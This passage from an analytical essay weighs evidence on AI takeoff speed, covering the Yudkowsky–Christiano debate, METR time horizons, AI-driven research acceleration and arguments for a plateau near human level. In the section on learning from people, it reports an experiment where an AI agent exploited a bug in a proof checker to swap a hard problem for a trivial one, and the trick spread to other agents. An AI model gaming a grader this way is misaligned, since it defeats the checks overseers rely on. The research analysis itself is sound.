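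Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently from the other six. Those four put the human groups much lower on agentic capabilities, so that AI would soon have passed all of them, and higher on fluid intelligence, so that the best AI models were still below the average human. Both placements fit the data equally well. The projected dates in the table come from the majority of six, but getting the same result from most runs of one program isn't good evidence that the result is right. Even within the majority, the 95 per cent intervals extend years beyond the dates in the table, in some cases to 2035.

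### What newer models add

The best models have kept improving since then. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174 on the Epoch index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, and the new score is above the recent trend. GPT-5 scored 150 when it came out in August 2025, so the best score rose 24 points in 15 months, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

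The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist estimates in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason step by step before they answer. If so, a straight line from 2022 to 2025 averages a slow period with a fast one and understates the recent pace, so the projection of October 2027 for top performers could be too late.

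In mathematics it almost certainly is. By October 2026, AI systems had solved problems that the best specialists had failed to solve for decades, which is much harder than scoring 90 per cent on a set of competition problems. Yet models from the same year couldn't meet an ordinary employer's standard for graphics and short articles. Progress on some tasks has been very quick. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of games at its basic difficulty.

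These differences look small when AI test scores are compared with each other. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, a gap of less than four months of progress at the recent pace of 24 points in 15 months. Compared with people, though, the same model can be years ahead on one skill and behind on another, because the tasks that are harder for people aren't always harder for AI.

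### Years, not days or decades

Yudkowsky's picture fails as a forecast that AI would go from average to brilliant almost overnight. On technical questions, where AI has done especially well, it took nearly two and a half years to go from the level of the average human to that of the domain expert, and going from average to top performer is projected to take about five years in total. Even that excludes the below-average part of the human range, because the index has no human group weaker than average.

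He was closer to the truth about how long AI would take to cross the human range compared with how long it took to get there. Counting from the checkers program of 1952, AI needed 70 years to reach the average human on general technical questions, and may need only five more to reach the best. Chess programs, by contrast, spent most of their history inside the human range. The most likely reason is that a simple program can play chess as well as a weak human, whereas a program must be far more sophisticated to compete with people at all in answering questions on any subject.

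Years are also an unreliable measure of distance because the effort put into AI each year has grown so much. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity have increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chess programs improved when few people worked on them and computers were weak. Crossing the human range in five years with today's investment could therefore take more work than crossing it in 40 years did in chess. If developers' spending levelled off, covering the same distance could take much longer.

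Alexander's idea of a machine that is superhuman at some things and subhuman at others fits the language models best. In the four-ability version, AI passed the top human group on scientific knowledge by 2023 and should pass it on fluid intelligence in 2028. That gap is about as long as the whole crossing on the single scale. An AI could therefore surpass the best humans at one skill before it reached average humans at another.

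## What the step from apes to humans implies for the speed of AI progress

AI took years to improve from the bottom to the top of the human range on technical questions, but it could improve much faster beyond that range. People who expect this often point to the evolution of humans from ape-like ancestors.

### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares give the argument on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It runs roughly as follows:

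1. A human brain is much like a chimpanzee's made three or four times larger, with some different wiring, a more developed prefrontal cortex and no extra part for engineering.
2. Our ancestors' brains became larger and better a little at a time.
3. Humans still ended up with abilities that took them to the moon, and they got there quickly by the standards of evolution.
4. So a modest and gradual change in a brain can have an enormous effect, as a small change in a uranium pile can.
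5. The same could happen to AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when this would happen. Because we don't know which change in the human brain mattered most, we can't tell how far today's AI models are from an equivalent change. Making the models three or four times larger again might be enough, or it might take a new design and ten years of research. Their main claim, that superintelligence would kill everyone, doesn't depend on a sudden leap, because they think a slow arrival would be just as deadly. A possible leap matters to them because people who wait until AI matches humans at everything might have very little time to act.

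Their own figures raise a difficulty. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That is more than a thousandfold increase in about four years, equivalent to between five and six successive enlargements of the size that separates chimpanzee brains from human ones. The models became far more capable over the whole period, but no single enlargement of that size set one model apart as humans stand apart from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky has said that many abilities seemed to appear all at once in GPT-3, but GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, a much bigger increase than the one from chimpanzees to humans.

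Evolution also produced brain enlargements that changed little, such as the one from baboons to gorillas. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander gives another example, the rough quadrupling of neurons from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees. Yudkowsky can accept this, since little should change below a threshold, but then a forecaster can't use the argument to work out which enlargement to worry about.

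### Turning neurons into dates

Suppose that AI's ability depended on effective compute as animals' ability seems to depend on neurons, and that effective compute (the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) grew tenfold a year. A human has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse, so AI would go from a mouse's level to a human's in about three years. The last step, from chimpanzee to human, is a threefold increase and would take 0.48 years (the base-10 logarithm of 3), or just under six months.

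The same calculation gives an absurd result for the recent past. On technical questions, AI matched the average person in late 2022 and had reached the level of human specialists by 2025. That was fast, but according to the calculation, three years of tenfold growth should have put AI as far above the average person as people are above mice.

Neurons are a poor unit of comparison. Each neuron connects to thousands of others, and a model's parameters correspond more closely to those connections than to the neurons. Elephants also have far more neurons than people when the whole brain is counted.

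Developers usually train larger models on more data, and the compute needed is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data. Tripling both takes nine times the compute, or 11 months of growth instead of six. Multiplying both by 1,200 takes 1.44 million times the compute, which would take a little over six years. Treating neuron count as a measure of model size rather than training compute is reasonable, and it doubles the estimated time to go from mouse to human.

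More importantly, a mouse brain with 1,200 times as many neurons would not be a human brain. Evolution also redesigned the brain, and the neuron count doesn't measure how much work that took. AI models haven't followed the same route either. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that GPT-3 was less intelligent than a chimpanzee in any deep sense, but better than one at a wide variety of problems expressed in text. There was no date when AI was at a mouse's level, so we can't time its progress from that point.

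Alexander calculates that if the 500 million years since the Cambrian period correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years from chimpanzees to humans correspond to about one year. He rightly calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced", since there is no reason to expect AI development and natural selection to proceed at proportional speeds.

Beliefs about the brain can still affect a forecast less directly. Someone who thinks the human brain contains intricate machinery that apes lack should expect AI developers to need an equivalent, which could take a long time to find, while someone who thinks it is an enlarged ape brain that acquired language should expect developers to have less left to discover. Language models are evidence for the second view, since they learned grammar from large amounts of text by a general method, without a purpose-built language faculty.

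The argument for a leap depends on the continuity view, even though that view can sound like the more cautious one. If a small difference between brains had a huge effect, a small improvement to an AI model might too. If the effect required many new mechanisms, developers would probably have to find them one by one, and progress would be more gradual. Either way, much of the effect came after the brain had stopped changing. People who lived before farming had much the same brains as people today, but they had no mathematics or rockets.

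### Christiano's reply

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) answered an earlier version of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. He thinks simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology, science and culture could go unused for millions of years because selection didn't favour these abilities. Once selection began to favour them, the changes followed in quick succession.

Evolution also doesn't select traits because they will help an animal's distant descendants. And it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by teaching the next generation, even if their group gains a lot. AI developers have neither limitation. Christiano writes that they "will be optimizing for usefulness", so they should adopt each useful improvement as it becomes available.

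Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When the chief executive notices, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. The company suddenly seems vastly more capable, but only because it had neglected something obvious for years. A company that had cared about profit all along would never have had such a jump.

Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It now doubles about every 25 years, growing at under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19 per cent a year, so his "slow" takeoff would still be faster than any growth in economic history. According to Alexander, Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about a third.

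Yudkowsky answered this argument in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He agrees that AI's path should look at least somewhat different if developers aim for generality. But he points out that evolution produced humans by adding a fairly small number of genes to an animal adapted to an ape's life, and that brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also design nuclear power plants. He concludes that, even though evolution wasn't selecting for technology, there must be designs for minds in which "you move a bump and get a lump of capability".

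He also doubts that an almost finished version of an invention usually has a large share of the finished version's impact. For example, no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin used 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

This shows that Christiano's reply can't rule out a leap, but not that developers would go from useless systems to transformative ones in a single step. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, notes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that an animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive, whereas people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities. An AI that can do half of a programmer's job already earns money, so developers have a reason to build it and then improve it. That makes gradual progress more likely for AI than it was for apes.

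### What developers might miss

Ngo doubts the reply for other reasons. The reply works only if simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and if AI developers will keep pursuing every simple change that would make their systems much more useful. He gave these claims probabilities of 50 and 30 per cent, so the probability that both are true would be 15 per cent if they were independent. But he thought it was very hard to say exactly what either claim means, and working through the argument moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

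He considers three explanations for why other animals never developed advanced culture, and gives each a rough probability of being the most important:

- Selection didn't favour the necessary skills, as Christiano believes (45 per cent).
- The skills aren't very useful until an animal is already good at thinking and at dealing with others (40 per cent).
- The skills are too complex to evolve in an animal without those other abilities (15 per cent).

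If usefulness was the obstacle, culture could have become valuable quite suddenly. Suppose each learner in a chain has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly. On average, the tenth learner is the first to fail. At 95 per cent it is the twentieth, and at 99 per cent the hundredth. Small improvements in copying therefore make skills last much longer, whatever evolution is selecting for.

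Similar arithmetic applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from mistakes has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5 per cent, it has an even chance of completing 138 steps. The agent might seem only slightly more reliable on short tasks, but it could complete longer tasks that it used to fail.

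Ngo also thinks developers can overlook important ideas for years. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. Christiano could reply that overlooked ideas rarely cause large jumps, since AI Impacts has found that such jumps are uncommon in the history of technology. But computing power keeps growing while an idea goes unnoticed, so an idea that works better with more computing power will cause a larger jump the later someone finds it.

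Even developers who know what abilities they want may have to train on whatever they can measure and hope the rest follow, which would leave some abilities as neglected as culture was in apes. Recent evidence supports this concern. Developers have made rapid progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, but the choice of a research direction is harder to score. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

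AI systems that are better at coding than at judgement seem a little like Christiano's chimpanzees. If someone finds an efficient way to train judgement, it could improve quickly in systems that are already superhuman at much else. It could also improve slowly if it is harder to learn.

### If culture made the difference

If humans pulled ahead of apes mainly through culture, AI may not be able to repeat what caused the leap. Apes had almost no stored knowledge to learn from, so they had little to gain from becoming better learners, and without better learners, knowledge could not build up. Once humans got past this obstacle, knowledge and the ability to learn increased together.

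AI models never faced that obstacle, because developers trained them on a huge amount of human writing from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. They write that AI systems had some knowledge of language, science and industry "from the get-go", so these may not be thresholds for AI as they were for humans.

Pope emphasizes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that most of what other animals learn is lost when they die. Humans leaped ahead when they began to pass their learning on. AI developers don't face this loss, because they can copy a trained model along with everything it has learned.

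AI models do have a version of this limitation after training. A model that works out how to fix an unusual fault for one customer generally doesn't remember the solution when it works for the next. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding AI back, and that something might "click" once developers fix them. If millions of copies could add what they learned to a common store, that would be much more like the beginning of human culture than training on human books was. So although the cultural explanation makes one kind of leap less likely, it suggests that another might come from models sharing what they learn.

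### Whether the human level is a tipping point

Even if some threshold lies ahead, it needn't be at the human level. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argues that nothing about human intelligence makes it a natural starting point for runaway growth. Human ability spans part of a long spectrum that also includes cockroaches and mice. Anyone who puts a tipping point there has to say whether it is at the level of the average person or of the most intelligent person who ever lived. Walsh adds that Copernicus and Darwin both showed people they were less special than they thought.

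He did expect superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and he allows that there may be a tipping point at a level other than human intelligence. He also considers the reply that humans are special because only they can design new intelligence. He thinks this reply assumes the point in dispute, that people are intelligent enough to build a machine that can set off runaway growth.

Yampolskiy (2017) argues in *The Singularity May Be Near* that the human level is special because, under the Church–Turing thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper is equivalent to a universal Turing machine.

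But if universality were the tipping point, computers would have passed it in the middle of the twentieth century, and no runaway growth followed. As with Deutsch's argument, the outcome depends on the program the computer runs, and the thesis doesn't establish how intelligent that program must be to improve AI. Yampolskiy thinks a system below the human level might be able to improve itself, but that one at the human level might not, since people can read their own DNA and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence.

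Walsh's better argument is that skill at a task differs from skill at improving one's own abilities. He wrote in 2016 that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this hadn't helped them improve the methods that trained them. People had made all those improvements. Yampolskiy replies that a system superior to humans in every field would also be superior at AI research. He still thinks Walsh's argument is probably the strongest of his objections, because we don't know whether a system can improve its own intelligence in this way.

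### Better minds and faster research

Under Walsh's distinction, AI could leap ahead in two ways. A modest change to a model's size or design might give it a new kind of general ability that makes it much more capable. Or AI systems might speed up AI research, producing better systems that would speed it up further.

Human evolution is a precedent only for a leap in general ability, since early humans didn't redesign their own brains. Their closest equivalent to a feedback loop was culture, which mostly changed what people knew. The case for an intelligence explosion driven by AI research therefore needs other evidence, whether or not the comparison with apes holds.

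Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it, so self-improvement should speed up gradually. Yudkowsky objects that the mediocre AI might come only a month earlier. He argues that humans went from slightly improving how they think to building AI systems almost instantly on the timescale of evolution. He also compares self-improvement to nuclear fission near its critical threshold.

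Alexander found the fission comparison confusing because neutrons disappear, whereas improvements to an AI don't. Any system that can keep improving itself will eventually make significant progress. The speed depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. He also doubts that AI would go straight from useless to self-sufficient in research, because interns do much of the work in some laboratories but still need a professor for the hardest problems.

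A leap caused by a new general ability would appear in the data as one model far above the trend, followed by others once competitors learned how to copy the ability. A leap caused by faster research would instead make the trend steeper, probably first at the companies with the best AI.

### The record to late 2026

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The figures for the first four models in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

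| Model | Release | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The horizon has doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

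This is clearly acceleration, but a leap is hard to find. The last two models' estimates differ by a factor of more than two, but their intervals overlap. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because there were too few long tasks. So METR could have missed a jump at the top of the scale or mistaken noise for one.

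The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that improved steadily would seem to speed up between 3 and 30 minutes. The doubling time is more robust. It changed by less than 10 per cent under every method that the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) used, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, to allow for errors in the human times.

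Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides better evidence of a jump. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of AI ability, then checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, a pair of straight lines, one for models that reason step by step and one for the rest, described the results best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply.

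So there was a sudden gain in 2024, and a change in method seems to have contributed more to it than size. That fits Yudkowsky's view that breakthroughs come from new ideas as well as from greater size. But several things changed within a few months, including how much computation models used to answer a question, so Epoch can't say which change mattered. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, so the jump may have been narrow, and it was certainly much smaller than the one from apes to humans.

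Making AI training runs larger has not, by itself, produced such dramatic gains. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls having thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025. By August, developers had completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but progress was somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

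There are now signs of the other kind of leap, through AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The main measure gives 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

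If METR is right, AI's skill at tasks has begun to improve AI, which Walsh said had not happened by 2016. But the estimate is fragile. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The tasks again have clear right answers, whereas AI research also needs the kind of judgement that models lacked in METR's November tests.

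Christiano would expect a doubling of speed from AI that is still mediocre at AI research. Yudkowsky's view allows it too, because he expects trends to stay smooth until they break. The two views differ about what comes next, and so far we can only extrapolate. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The acceleration will compound only if better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down.

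## Whether machine intelligence would level off near the human level

Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, but it assumes that no obstacle slows progress. Many people expect one, and some think AI will stall at about the level of the people it learns from. A "plateau" could mean that AI stops improving, that it improves ever more slowly, or that it keeps improving but the extra ability makes less and less difference to the world. Only the first would keep machines near the human level for good, but most arguments for a plateau support one of the other two, weaker predictions.

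### Harder problems and slow experiments

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017) that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. People with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional things, which suggested to him that their circumstances limit them more than their brains do. He also thought that most human ability lies in books, tools and institutions, so one very clever machine couldn't far surpass the civilization around it. He wrote that science has far more researchers than it used to but advances at roughly the same pace because discoveries get harder to make.

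If Chollet is right, there will be no intelligence explosion, but machine intelligence could still rise past the human level. Steady progress eventually passes any fixed level, including that of the best human. AI models have also been trained on much of what civilization has written down, so they start with a good part of what he thinks an isolated brain lacks.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related case in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024). He rejects the hypothesis that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is far beyond people. He expects good ideas to get harder to find, slow steps in the research to hold up the fast ones, and physical resources to run short. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess. But steady gains still took chess programs well past the best human players.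 Programs kept improving after one beat the world champion in 1997, and the best now rate hundreds of points above any person.

Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, is concerned more with how much machine intelligence will achieve than with how intelligent machines become. He thinks intelligence needs fast, clear feedback. Mathematics, coding and weather forecasting provide it, and AI has done well in them. An experiment on living tissue can take years to produce a result, however clever its designer. People use intelligence first where the feedback is best, so the remaining problems are the ones where intelligence helps least.

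One of his examples is the atomic bomb. The laboratory at Los Alamos, with many of the world's best physicists, accounted for only 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80 per cent went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Another is the aeroplane. Samuel Langley had government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his plane fell into the Potomac. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel before building a plane that flew.

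The cost of Los Alamos is a poor measure of what thinking contributed, since scientists and engineers also had to work out how to build the plants. The Wrights won by testing the right things as well as by running more tests, because they had realised that a plane, like a bicycle, could be unstable as long as the rider kept correcting it. Suppose that finding a cure takes ten five-year trials, one after another. Someone who guessed well enough to need only two would finish in 10 years instead of 50, but even one trial would take five years. Slow experiments therefore limit how quickly a superintelligence could cure a disease, but they don't stop a machine from becoming far better than people at choosing the trials.

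### Learning from people

If a model learns by imitating what people write, its skill might level off near that of the writers. Unlike the arguments from harder problems and slow experiments, this is a reason to expect a plateau at the human level in particular. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that, on present trends, new internet data won't be enough to sustain even today's pace of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for a system that is already better than they are.

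For some tasks, developers can train AI systems without relying only on human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. It searched ahead from each position and usually found a better move than its first guess. Training on those moves improved its guesses, and the next search started from the better guesses. Language models now learn mathematics and coding in a similar way, by making many attempts and learning from the ones that succeed. On these tasks, a model that starts by learning from human writing needn't be limited to the level of ability in that writing.

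The method fails without a reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and it gets worse above the human level, where graders have no better human answer to compare with. They describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the problems got hard, one agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread to others. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. But if a flawed grader gives the trick full marks, further training will make agents better at cheating instead of mathematics.

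Another worry is that AI models can only recombine concepts that people have already formed. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. They think it highly improbable that a model built with today's methods, and trained on as much text as today's models but only on science from before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. They may be right, but a person with the same library couldn't have done it either. People needed more than two centuries of new mathematics and measurements to get from Newton to Einstein. The thought experiment is good evidence that reading alone isn't enough for such discoveries, but weaker evidence that machines that can also run experiments would level off near the human level.

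### A measure with no mark at the human level

Genewein and colleagues, who include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, think AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. They take their idea of intelligence from a formula that Legg and Hutter published in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which could be a person, an ape or a program.
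- μ is an environment, meaning a world with its own rules and a reward that depends on what happens in it.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale that stops at 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that could simulate the environment. Simple environments have short programs.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10.
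- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.

An imaginary agent called AIXI would get the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly, but programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power. The simplest ones need enormous increases in computing power for small gains.

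The formula doesn't mark out the human level, so anyone who expects a plateau there needs a reason from outside it. But we can't use the formula to tell how much room there is above people, because nobody can calculate a person's score. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. And an agent could do well on average across all computable worlds without being much use in this one, an objection that Genewein and colleagues mention themselves.

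### What more computing power buys

Genewein and colleagues make a more practical case by listing things that computers can do and brains can't. Developers can make an AI system read and think faster, give it more working memory, and move it to better hardware. They can also copy it exactly and let the copies share what they learn. All these advantages grow with computing power.

They estimate that computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, spending on it 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Multiplied together, these rates make effective compute grow about 11-fold a year, which they round down to 10. So even if each AI system stalled at the level of a competent person, a developer that could run 1,000 of them today could run a million in three years.

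A million competent minds working together don't necessarily match one brilliant mind. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. Research should be easier to divide among many workers than a chess move, since different groups can try different ideas, but nobody yet knows how well large groups of AI systems would divide it.

Besides the problems with data, concepts and evaluation, Genewein and colleagues list four other things that could slow AI down. Money, chips or energy could run short. Neural networks could turn out to be the wrong approach. Research could get harder, as it has in semiconductors, where doubling chip density takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Governments could also deliberately slow AI down, perhaps after an accident.

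None of these is closely tied to the human level, unless a government chose that level as a legal limit. Any of them could stop AI well below it or far above it. Genewein and colleagues think the growing difficulty of research might slow progress only slightly. If AI systems can do the work, little more than a year's growth in effective compute would supply 18 times as many researchers. But those researchers would also need computing power for their experiments, and running the AI researchers would already use much of it.

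Some limits apply to every mind. Fox (2024) writes in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no machine, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or compute anything that a Turing machine can't. Genewein and colleagues add that experiments take time, that measurements are never perfectly precise, and that some problems need more computation than anyone could supply. People are nowhere near most of these limits. Nerve signals, for example, travel at about 100 metres a second, and light is three million times faster. Even a superintelligence couldn't play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games to check, but chess programs already play far better than people.

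### A simple model of returns

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how fast the researchers improve compared with how fast the problems get harder. In a simple model, AI systems do all the AI research, and each doubling of the total research done so far produces *r* doublings of AI capability. The total must then grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) to double capability, so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI systems are also twice as capable after each doubling, so they do the same amount of research in half the time. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

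The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 years | 25 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 19 days | 3.4 years |

When *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time, about nine years for an *r* of 1.2, which can't really happen. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects such growth to end when the feedback loop can't get any faster. Every new AI system takes time to build, and Chan and colleagues put the length of current training runs at up to three months or more. If that time stayed fixed at three months and each system were ten times better than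 the last, AI would improve 10,000-fold in a year, which is extremely fast but still finite.

When *r* is below 1, diminishing returns slow progress and could make the wait very long, but they can't produce a ceiling on capability. With an *r* of 0.8, capability eventually grows as the fourth power of time, so doubling the time since the start makes AI about 16 times more capable. With an *r* of 0.5, capability grows by the same amount every year, which is roughly the steady pace Chollet described.

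In the model, the length of each doubling depends only on *r*, not on the level of capability, so progress would level off near the human level only if *r* fell sharply there. If anything, research should speed up around when machines can replace human researchers, because developers can add machines much faster than they can train people.

People could still slow progress if some research tasks required them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this case. Research capacity then grows only as fast as AI systems become more efficient or the share of human-only tasks shrinks, whichever is slower. Doubling the number of AI systems doing research helps little if they all have to wait for the same few people. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if research capacity, adjusted for duplicated work, grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

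### Estimates of the return on research

Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data on three areas of AI research to estimate *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster than it is today within about a year and a half.

In the simple model, a tenfold speed-up takes seven doublings at the top of that range, where *r* is 1.9, but 20 at the bottom, where it is 1.2. The true value could also be below 1 if the estimates are modestly wrong. They come from a period when people did most of the research and the computing power for experiments was growing quickly. Nobody knows whether experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, then on the limited data available, better software couldn't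 cause an explosion by itself, according to Chan and colleagues.

Ord adds that much of this work models greater efficiency, not greater intelligence. If AI systems become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many of them on the same computers, but each is only as intelligent as before. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also research how to make themselves more intelligent.

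*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) tries to include gains in ability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its very rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index were worth about 15 per cent more research effort. The 24-point gain from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 would then have to be worth a 29-fold increase in research effort. The last two years of progress suggest that the real figure is lower, so AI would still be below the threshold. The calculation depends on how much a better model adds to research, and there is almost no evidence on that. So the estimates leave open whether AI progress will speed up or slow down once machines do the research, though neither outcome would keep machines at the human level.

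### Where AI has passed the best people

AI has already surpassed the best people at some individual tasks, which should have been difficult if the human level were a natural stopping point. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could change people's minds about British policies more effectively than skilled human persuaders. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

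A typed conversation with a debater raised people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. A conversation with an AI system raised it by 4.6 points more. After eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. Across two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. In a separate test with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did.

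The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Word for word, then, the AI was about as persuasive as the best people, and its usual lead came from supplying far more information. This is a small example of what Genewein and colleagues expect, which is that a digital mind can be no better than an expert at each step and still be much better overall. The experiments covered only typed conversation, so they did not test whether a good debater would do better face to face.

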